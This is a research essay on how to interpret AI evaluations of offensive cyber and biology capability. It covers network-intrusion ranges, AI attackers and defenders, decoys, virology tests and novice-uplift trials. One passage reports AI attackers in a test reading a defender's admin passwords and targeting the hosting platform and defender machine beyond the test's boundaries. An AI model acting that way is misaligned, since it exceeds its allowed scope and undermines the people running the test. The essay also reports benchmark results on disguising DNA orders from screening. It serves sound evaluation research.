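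AISI also disabled Windows virtualization-based security, a standard set of protections, because it didn't work well with the software that ran the simulated machines. This set includes Credential Guard, which protects password hashes and other login secrets held in a computer's memory. Credential Guard doesn't protect the central account database on a domain controller, which holds the administrator's hash, so it might not have blocked the final step, but it could have blocked earlier ones. In ExploitGym, turning standard protections back on blocked most of Mythos Preview's successful attacks, so AISI's omission could matter a great deal.

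The Windows systems also had no security updates from September 2026 or later, though AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Many companies are at least that far behind, but a company that installs updates promptly would be a harder target.

The network's small size could have helped or hindered the models. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that companies accumulate, so an attacker had fewer possible ways in but also less to search. It also had no security team to investigate alerts. During the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, such a team would have had more than 15 hours to notice something.

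AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If the Astra models still succeed from outside, the router error made little difference to the result. If they succeed only from inside, the company's outer defences stopped them. But failure from outside would be ambiguous again, because with the router repaired there might be no way in. AISI would then need another model or a team of experts to break in before it could treat the failure as a sign that the models are weak.

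The institute would also learn more by changing one thing at a time. If it repaired the router, enabled Credential Guard and installed the latest updates all at once, and the success rate fell, it couldn't tell which change was responsible.

### Phones, databases and browsers

Zero Energy is a simulated company, while FrontierCyber uses real products, including phones, databases, browsers and image-processing software. For each challenge, Irregular sets the system, the objective and the agent's starting position, but not the route. To succeed, a model has to recover a hidden value that it can see only after achieving the objective. In one phone challenge, the model starts from an app with no special permissions and has to steal a file from the Downloads folder. In another, the model can only send the phone a text message, and one model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice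 assistant.

When evaluators plant a flaw, they have a good idea of how hard it is to find. Without a planted flaw, Irregular has to predict difficulty from features such as the programming language, how much scrutiny the code has already had, the protections in place and the number of steps an attack would probably need. It then compares its predictions with the results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following success rates.

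| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% (34 solved) | 38% (86 solved) |

The predictions didn't separate the first three levels well. Sol did about equally well on all of them, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. One possible reason is that some challenges rated easy are impossible. Irregular can judge that a product looks weak, but it can't confirm in advance that the product has a usable flaw, so it advises reading results across the whole suite rather than from any single challenge.

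GPT-6 Astra's successes also help explain Sol's failures. At least 86 challenges have a solution, so Sol solved at most 40% of the solvable ones. At least 63% of the Easy challenges have a solution, but Sol solved only 14% of them, which is at most 22% of the solvable ones. Before GPT-6 Astra's results, an evaluator could have taken that 14% as a sign that most of those products were secure. The same calculation would overstate GPT-6 Astra's success rate on solvable challenges, because most of the known solutions are its own. The 140 challenges it failed may be impossible, or the next model may solve many of them.

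Some challenges use an old version of a product with a publicly known flaw, and the model has to work out how to exploit it, so the 86 successes aren't 86 newly discovered flaws. In those challenges, evaluators know that the target has a flaw, but they don't necessarily know that it leads to the objective.

But GPT-6 Astra did find several flaws that nobody had reported. One, in a widely used open-source database, let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third let the model run its own code inside a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage from such an attack. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

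Successes like these make the test harder to reuse, because Irregular reports the flaws to the vendors, who can then fix them, and once a flaw is public, a later model may have learned about it in training. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same snapshot, a fixed version of the whole benchmark, and only when it tests them at the same time. It wouldn't compare a June run with a September run even on the same snapshot, because some flaws could have become public in between.

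### Networks built for real work

Other researchers have tested agents on networks that organisations built for their own use. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues gave ten security professionals and several AI agents access to a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their system, ARTEMIS, coordinates a group of agents and checks their findings before submitting them. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, behind one of the professionals. Existing agent set-ups, such as OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals.

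An agent's failure to find flaws would have been fairly informative in this study. A network of 8,000 machines almost certainly has flaws, and the professionals found some in this one. The larger and less tidy an open target is, the less likely it is that an agent found nothing because there was nothing to find. That explanation is much more plausible for a single, carefully checked program.

Nine of ARTEMIS's 11 reports were valid, or about 82%. That is far higher than the 7.5% in the earlier example of rare flaws, probably because the network had plenty of flaws and ARTEMIS filtered its own reports. The AI agents still made more false reports than the professionals did, and they struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. The university's IT staff knew about the study and allowed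 some activity they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show how ARTEMIS would have done against their usual defenses.

AISI tested its own cloud platform, where a model found the five-step attack described earlier. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains that staff spent two weeks searching a staging copy, which has the same defences as the live platform but no real data. They assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three methods:

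- A coding agent reviewed the source code for security problems.
- An autonomous agent tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't be able to read.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

The code review produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the problems were less serious than the model's ratings indicated, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and AISI had already dealt with others elsewhere in the code. Code review was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time because only the most experienced engineers could sort the findings.

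Both other methods found the five-step attack. An agent that has to reach forbidden data tests its theory as it goes, so it is less likely to report a flaw that another safeguard makes harmless. Every model found something worth fixing, and the tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000. AISI didn't publish a count of valid and invalid reports, so its false-report rate can't be compared with ARTEMIS's. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar case study, carried out with AISI.

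In AISI's monitoring, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions as a security event. A more advanced system detected only some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

### How far scores fall without a planted route

If a guaranteed route inflates scores, models should do worse on targets without one. Irregular also ran GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on more narrowly defined tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. The table compares those results with the two tests that had no planted route.

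| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular's tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, no planted flaws | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy, no planted route | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The expectation clearly held for Sol. It did well on the narrower tasks and had nearly completed The Last Ones by July, but it solved few FrontierCyber challenges and never completed Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra's performance still fell on real products, but not on the simulated company network.

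These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the planted route. CyScenarioBench was already hard for Sol, so long attacks can lower scores on their own. Zero Energy has no planted route, but it also has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and AISI can't say exactly how much harder it is. A cleaner experiment would run the same model on two copies of the same network, one with a planted route and one without.

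The two open tests also seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. Irregular concluded that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI watched it take over a network that specialists had hardened. The difference may come from the kinds of targets they tested. A company network depends on many products and many decisions by the people who set them up, and one bad decision, such as the router error in Zero Energy, can expose the rest. An up-to-date phone or browser has fewer such mistakes to exploit, and its manufacturer may have spent years removing them.

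Older models also had some success without a planted route. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025 and still outperformed most of the professionals on a large network where flaws were common. How far a score falls therefore depends on the target as well as the model. An evaluator who used Sol's failures on Zero Energy to discount the score of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, on The Last Ones would have predicted failure on a network that Astra broke into in every run it finished.

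## Adding a defender who detects and responds

Security software ran on the machines in Zero Energy, but no security team read its alerts. Most of the other tests described so far had neither, so their results apply to unopposed attackers. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026), which tested agents on a range with several subnets and domain controllers, acknowledges this limit. The range had no active defender and no penalty for detection, so the study covers how agents plan and recover from errors, not how they would cope with a defender.

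### What a defender does to a long attack

A defender can notice the intruder, cut off its access, change the passwords it has stolen, and plant decoys that waste its time or reveal its presence. Even a slow defender sets a deadline, because the intruder has to finish before the defender responds.

Detection and response matter more in longer attacks. If a defender has a 5% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and removing it permanently, a three-step attack still gets through 86% of the time. An attacker who made no other mistakes would finish the 32 steps of The Last Ones only 19% of the time (0.95^32). That attacker would finish 52% of the time if the chance were 2% per step, and 3% of the time if it were 10%.

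The 5% has to cover both detection and response, since an alert that nobody acts on doesn't hinder the attacker. For example, one step in ten might set off an alert, and staff might act on half of the alerts. Agents also take far more than 32 actions to complete 32 steps, and their failed attempts can set off alerts too. A defender would therefore hinder an agent that relies on trial and error more than an agent that usually gets a step right the first time.

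Changing passwords hinders an intruder less if the intruder can steal the new ones. If each step had a 5% chance of sending the agent back to the start, instead of ending the attack, the agent would need about 83 steps on average to complete a 32-step chain, and with a generous token budget it would usually still finish. But if the old password was the only way to reach the next machine, changing it removes the planted route, and the task no longer has a guaranteed solution.

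Delays matter most when there is a deadline. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes, so a team that always removed intruders within five hours would have stopped all 12 of the model's runs, at least at the pace it worked without time pressure.

### Five kinds of defence

Evaluators can add a defence in several ways, listed here from the simplest to the most elaborate.

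| Defence | Cost | Repeatability | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging only | Low | High, and evaluators can re-score old logs with new alert rules | How soon and how often the attack would set off alerts |
| Penalties for alerts | Low | High while the alert rules stay the same | Whether the model can succeed quietly when noise has a price |
| Automated endpoint protection | Moderate, with hours of running and resetting | Lower, because vendors change their products | Whether the attack gets past a product that companies use |
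| Human responders | High | Low, because staff learn from each run | Whether the attack beats a particular team |
| AI defenders | Usually under $20 in tokens for an hour | Moderate, because agents vary from run to run | Whether the attack beats a particular model and set-up |

Evaluators can roughly estimate from logs alone what a defender would have changed. They note when the first alert appeared, assume a response time, and count only what the model had achieved before the defender would have responded. If the first alert came after 40 minutes and a company would take an hour to respond, they count the model's first 100 minutes. But they can't tell from a log what the model would have done after losing its access.

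Evaluators who penalise alerts need to tell the model what the penalty is, for example that a third alert ends the run. They also have to choose the alert rules carefully, since weak rules may miss activity that better ones would detect.

Commercial endpoint protection is more realistic but harder to control. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) installed Microsoft Defender XDR on a network of eight machines and attacked it with NodeZero, an automated attack product sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. Each experiment took up to four hours. In early trials, alerts left over from one run made Defender rate the machines as high-risk in the next. Defender then isolated machines, locked accounts and stopped NodeZero so early that several runs in a row produced almost no results, which would have made the attacker look weak to anyone who missed the cause.

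Prinos and Brush now clear the alerts and reset every machine after each experiment, though they still have to release locked accounts by hand. The product's automatic behaviour also varied during the evaluation, and Microsoft doesn't disclose how the product makes its decisions. If a model's score drops from one month to the next, the cause may be a change in the software rather than a worse model.

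Human responders require the most staff time. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes an Ohio defence exercise that occupied the National Guard, state agencies and private companies for four days. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra had a median length of more than 15 hours, so staffing one analyst position throughout would have taken about 180 hours. The defenders would also have known the network and the attack much better by the twelfth run than at the start.

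### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

AI defenders avoid most of that expense. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on three tiers of infrastructure and added AI defenders on two of them. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the models they tested, or for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the most realistic networks.

The first tier consisted of two practice labs from the training company Hack The Box, which doesn't let researchers add defenders. Claude Opus 4.5 captured all five flags in a two-machine lab in 77 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags in a 15-machine lab. A team of Opus 4.6 agents appeared to capture 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14.

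The second tier was MHBench, an open-source set of networks with up to 30 machines. In one-hour sessions without a defender, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags across eight networks, and Alias Robotics' smaller model, alias2-mini, captured none. The researchers then added defenders to two of the networks in three arrangements: one agent on a single important machine, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent controlling all the machines.

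The third tier used two professional training ranges. One simulated a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other used about 15 machines for a military intelligence scenario involving a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords, monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself.

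Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every test in the table. The MHBench rows give flags captured, and the last two rows give machines taken over.

| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defends | alias2-mini defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines, agent on one | 6 of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines, agents on all or one controlling all | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines, agent on one (three placements) | 20 of 30 | 18, 20, 21 | 18, 20, 20 |
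| 30 machines, agents on all or one controlling all | 20 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Company range | 11 in 4 h 11 min | 6 in 12 h 9 min | 11 in 4 h 45 min |
| Military range | 16 in about 48 h | 0 in 6 h 53 min | 0 in 4 h 39 min |

According to the paper's abstract, defenders reduced the attacker's success "to 0–55%". *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, says "by 0–55%", which would make the defenders much less effective. The results support "to". On the company range, the attacker went from 11 machines to 6, which is 55% of the original number, a reduction of 45%. Where its success fell to zero, the reduction was 100%, which is outside the range given in the follow-up.

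The drop to 0–55% applies only to the better defences. When a defending agent ran on only one machine, the attacker captured 67% of the flags on the small network and 60% to 70% on the large one. Without a defender, it had captured 67% on the large network. The paper reports that these single-machine defenders stopped 30% to 40% of captures on the large network, but that figure counts every flag the attacker didn't get, including ten that it had also missed without a defender.

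The effect on the two professional ranges is harder to judge, because each defended set-up had only one run and the undefended runs varied widely. In another undefended session on the company range, the attacker also took only 6 machines, after several workstations crashed. On the military range, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take the 16 machines. In the first session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, it took only 3, all firewalls. The defended runs lasted five to seven hours, so it is fairer to compare their zero machines with those 3 than with the full 16.

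On the military range, Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. Another defender, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own machine, watched the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. The attacker still took over nothing, which the researchers attribute to the range's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts. These protections may also explain part of Opus 4.6's success, since a nearly useless defender got the same result.

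On the company range, Opus 4.6 changed all the domain's passwords but did not change the monitoring system's default passwords. That system had recorded the new domain passwords in its logs, where the attacker read them and used them to take over the domain. alias2-mini noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but the faster detection didn't help it. It changed no passwords and locked itself out after four hours.

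The follow-up repeated the contest 20 times, with Opus 4.6 imitating five government-linked hacking groups. The attacker succeeded in all ten runs on the company range, and failed or reached a stalemate in all ten on the military range, whichever model was defending. In eight of the successful runs, it took over the defender's tool for managing machines. The study didn't measure how much the defenders helped, because every run had one. But the clean split between the ranges suggests that the network mattered more than the defending model or the attacker's style.

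### Hardening before the attack and response during it

Most of the zeros on MHBench came from hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker uses them. On the six-machine network, a defending agent with control of every machine hardened them all within three minutes. Without a defender, the attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. The defender had therefore closed the planted route before the attacker could use it.

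In the earlier formula, hardening lowers q, the share of targets with a findable route, while response raises d, the chance that a defender stops the attack. Evaluators need to distinguish hardening from response because they support different conclusions about the model. Failure on a hardened network, like failure on an open target, is weak evidence of the attacker's skill. But if an attacker was making progress until a defender threw it out, that progress shows how far it can get.

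The hardening was also more drastic than most companies could accept. On the 30-machine network, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. The researchers measured success by flags and machines, not by whether the servers still provided their services, so a defender could have earned a perfect score by disconnecting the network. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises companies to monitor a new rule for 30 days before letting it block anything, because a bad rule can stop ordinary business software from working.

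To separate the two effects, evaluators could run the same range in four ways:

- with no defender
- with a defender that hardens the network and then leaves
- with a defender that may act only after the first alert
- with a defender that does both

After any hardening, evaluators should rerun the known solution script. If it fails, the planted route is gone and the network has become an open target, or perhaps an unsolvable control. They should also check that ordinary users can still log in and use the services.

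AI defenders also need protection from the attacker. In one early experiment, the attacker and defender shared a management machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved the two to separate machines. Blocked attackers also targeted the platform hosting the range and the defender's machine, until the researchers put both off limits in the instructions. Adding a defender can therefore make an attacker more likely to leave the test's boundaries, which is a good reason to tighten the network controls first.

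### Agents that attack and defend at once

An earlier contest did penalise defenders for breaking their own services. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches on Hack The Box with Claude Sonnet 4 in every role. Both teams in a match received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own while breaking into the other. Each team had a defending agent with the administrator's password and an attacking agent that was given only the address of the opponent's machine. Teams earned points for capturing flags and for keeping their services available.

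Whether defence came out ahead depended on what counted as a successful defence.

| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| The attacker got into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| The defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| It fixed a flaw and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| It did both, and the opponent never got in | 15.2% |

Defence succeeded almost twice as often as attack by the loosest definition, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). By the strictest definition, attack succeeded almost twice as often, but the difference wasn't significant. The researchers present the study as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers, but with only 46 teams, it can't rule out a sizeable advantage for the attacker.

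The definitions also involve different kinds of task. Fixing one flaw on a machine you control is easier than keeping every intruder out, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. For a capability estimate, the strictest definition is usually the most relevant, because fixing one flaw doesn't protect a company's data if an attacker can steal it through another.

The percentages imply that 33 teams suffered no break-in, but only seven of them had both fixed a flaw and kept their services fully available. The other 26 had fixed nothing or disrupted a service, so many probably avoided a break-in because the attacker was weak or ran out of time. Captured flags decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. Every match had defenders, so the contest can't show how much they lowered the attackers' success.

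### Decoys

Decoys are fake accounts, files or machines that no legitimate user needs, so an alert from one is rarely false. Tracebit (2026), a company that sells decoys and acknowledges its bias, says its earlier tests showed that decoys can warn defenders before an AI attacker's first critical action. It doesn't expect fast detection alone to be enough against more capable attackers, so it now also studies whether decoys can slow an attack and make it more expensive. An agent spends time and tokens on each decoy it investigates, and the defender has to set the decoy up only once.

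Other systems try to keep the agent away from the real target. *AgentSnare* (2026) describes a system that adds fake files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has already done. Attackers made three attempts at each of 15 CVE-Bench tasks and never exploited the real target. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a lure leaves the real route open and works only if the agent prefers the lure. Its system sends everything a confirmed attacker does, including a working attack, to an isolated copy of the target. In a test with such a copy, the scoring program must distinguish the copy's flags from real ones, or it will count a trapped agent as successful.

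*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* doesn't compare its system directly with other decoy systems, so it can't show which approach works better. Evaluators also need to know what decoys add to an ordinary defence. *Optional Traps* (2026) examines whether decoys further reduce an agent's success on an already hardened system, and whether agents take them when a genuine weakness is also available. Without a genuine weakness, an agent would fail whether or not it fell for the decoys, so evaluators could easily overestimate the decoys' effect.

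Decoys also work less well on an agent that expects them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attack agent that identified 97% of decoy systems when its instructions told it what to look for, compared with 19% without those instructions. Real attackers can write such instructions too, so a decoy test should include an agent that has them. Otherwise, its result will apply only to attackers who don't expect decoys.

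### RAND's call for active defenders

In June 2026, researchers at the think tank RAND called for hacking tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. In their earlier study, people had eight hours to solve capture-the-flag tasks with AI chatbots from August 2025. The participants almost never solved the harder tasks, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions that required no hacking knowledge.

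Sperisen and colleagues concluded that such tasks were close to saturation and that passive ranges might soon follow. They added that AI may be helping defenders too, which a test of attack alone can't measure. Their results are good evidence that undefended tasks no longer separate the best models, but they don't indicate how much a defender would lower the scores. The researchers also warned that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how skilled the defenders are.

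One reply is that many real networks have nobody watching them, so a static range is realistic enough. Prinos and Brush cite some evidence for this. In a test of 11 commercial protection products, most neither blocked nor recorded the majority of attacks. In a four-year study, security teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01%, or two to 13 a day, came from real attacks. For a company that would miss those few alerts, d is close to zero and the undefended score needs little correction.

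Averaging watched and unwatched networks together would hide this. Suppose half of all companies never catch anyone, while the other half have a 10% chance of removing an intruder at each step. If every company had the average chance of 5%, a faultless 32-step attack would succeed 19% of the time. With the actual split, it would succeed every time against the first group and 3% of the time against the second, or about 52% overall. Evaluators should therefore report results for unwatched and well-watched networks separately.

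The defender in a test can also be stronger or weaker than a real one. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the defender knew an attack was coming, had administrator rights everywhere and had no customers whose service it could disrupt. But it also left factory passwords in place, and one defender model, alias2-mini, locked itself out. A score from such a test applies to the specific defender, network and amount of warning tested.

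Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see an advantage in using AI on both sides, because the defender will improve along with the attacker and the range won't become too easy. But this makes the score harder to interpret, because if both improve, the attacker's success rate could stay at 50% while the danger to a company with last year's defences grows sharply. Evaluators can guard against this by testing every new model against both a current defender and an old one that stays unchanged.

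Defenders might also do well in tests only because the attackers are noisy. An agent trained and tested in static environments has no reason to be quiet. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it still set off thousands of alerts, and they say their results probably overestimate how well defenders detect attacks. An instruction is weaker than a penalty, though, and newer models may follow it better. *AgentCyberRange* put decoys, protective software or a monitoring operator in some of its networks. The agents triggered decoys and left warning signs, but they also altered some attacks until they got past the protection.

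Noise from an attacker doesn't always help the defender. Tracebit quotes the AI company Hugging Face on a real intrusion by an AI agent, in which staff had to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new paths. The thousands of failed attempts hid the one that worked. Counting the alerts an agent triggers is therefore a poor substitute for testing it against a defender who has to interpret them.

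Evaluators can test whether a model has to trigger alerts to succeed by running it on the same range with and without a penalty for alerts. If the penalty reduces alerts but not the success rate, the model didn't need the noisy methods, and a real attacker could instruct it to avoid them. If the success rate falls too, the model depends on methods that a watchful company has a chance of catching.

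## Judging biology tests with keyed answers and working protocols

Biology tests have no live defender either, but most of the obstacles they leave out aren't people. Cells die, contamination ruins samples, suppliers turn down orders, the law restricts some materials, and beginners lack hands-on laboratory skill. The guaranteed solution also takes a different form. In a knowledge test, it is a keyed answer, which the question writers have recorded as correct. In a planning or laboratory test, it is usually a protocol, a written procedure that scientists have already shown to work.

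In the earlier formula, q is close to 1 for someone copying a published protocol, as it is for an attacker who picks machines with a known flaw. The uncertain terms are s, the person's chance of carrying out the protocol, and d, the chance that bad luck, a missing ingredient or a refused order stops an attempt that would otherwise have worked. A knowledge test measures only part of s and doesn't measure d.

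### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several AI companies use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies the open-weight model Beam, describes the test's July 2026 release. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

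Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. On the text-only questions, experts scored 21.1%, while the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Beam and Kimi K3 scored 56.4%, 52% and 50.5%, respectively.

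Differences of a few points mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the software that runs the test. Under the old version, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, the opposite of their order under the new one.

The strict scoring also makes the gap between models and experts look wider than it is. If a question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly 78% of the time, they get the whole question right only about 23% of the time (0.78^6). A model that judges each statement correctly 91% of the time scores 57%. The model is still clearly better, but scoring two and a half times as high doesn't mean it knows two and a half times as much.

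This format gives away less than an ordinary multiple-choice question, because a model can't just pick the least implausible option. But it still supplies a list of things to consider. A researcher whose cells have died has to come up with the possible causes, and may not have recorded the detail that would identify the right one.

### Agents with biology tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three practical tasks: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, disguising fragments from the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and programming a liquid-handling robot. Programs graded the work against fixed criteria and gave partial credit. Biologists with PhDs or similar experience had up to five hours per task and averaged 33%, 22% and 20%, respectively.

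Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worst on the task of disguising fragments, the only one with no published protocol. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on that task with 78%, and the other models that didn't refuse most of it scored between 39% and 57%. This is some evidence that a known method makes a biology task easier for a model, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

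The expert scores are probably too low. Liu and colleagues required the biologists to write code, though many would normally use a design website or work by hand. Some lost points through programming errors, so part of the models' lead comes from better programming.

The grading can also err in both directions. Anthropic warns that the screening task may reject approaches that could work and pass designs that would do nothing in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the task. When Reflection AI ran its own version, Beam often proposed methods that the grading rubric didn't recognise and got little or no credit. An evaluator who knows one solution can miss another, as can happen in CyberGym, where only one flaw earns credit.

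Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. All three attempts produced the correct DNA, a better result than in simulation. In the simulated test, the model often hadn't checked its programs in the simulator, but in the laboratory a human assistant sent back every error message until the program ran. The assistant also supplied a commercial kit and told the model what was in each container, so the materials were sure to work.

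Some newer tests require agents to work out more of the problem themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the knowledge to do so. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an equally good alternative could lose points.

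OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. It notes that many benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and ambiguous images. Testing on published images resembles the medical studies that compared very sick patients with very healthy ones.

### Removing the correct option

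An evaluator can measure how much a model relies on the keyed answer by removing it. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open), using questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. Six models answered the original and modified versions.

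Every model did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. The other three models lost 26 to 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that models depend on familiar answer patterns more than their benchmark scores suggest.

Some models may instead have known the right answer, seen that it was missing, and still been reluctant to choose "none". Adding the same phrase to unaltered questions as a wrong option would help show how readily models choose it. No doctors took the altered test, so we can't compare the models' drop in score with a human one. The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, dropped the least. All six models tested are now old.

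Even the altered questions have a correct answer on the list. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer. Some had false premises or no known answer. Others were ordinary mathematics and science questions from which the team had deleted the necessary background. The right response was to abstain, for example by saying that information was missing.

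Results in AbstentionBench ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no correct abstentions on a medical set. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and models sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not abstain. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often in AbstentionBench. An AI judge scored the benchmark and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

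The two studies show that picking out correct statements and noticing that a question has no good answer are separate abilities, and VCT measures mainly the first. They don't show that a model which passes VCT lacks the knowledge. Neither study tested virology or a 2026 model, so their results can't be used to work out how much to discount a VCT score.

Experts who tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities saw a related weakness. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it. In September, Mythos 5.1 still gave optimistic plans and revised them only when challenged, although some testers found that it pushed back on weak ideas. Such a model is more useful to an expert, who can tell when to challenge it, than to a beginner.

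Evaluators could test for this directly by adding questions in which every statement is wrong, and harmless protocols with a fatal mistake or a missing measurement. They would also need to penalize false alarms on sound protocols, with the kind of penalty described earlier for false reports.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised uplift trial, which compared people who had AI help with people who didn't, in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. All participants first had four hours of training in using AI. They then attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading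 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the middle three. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

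That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Among all participants, no task showed a statistically significant difference, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). The risk ratio was 1.25, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.97 to 1.60 calculated from the counts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

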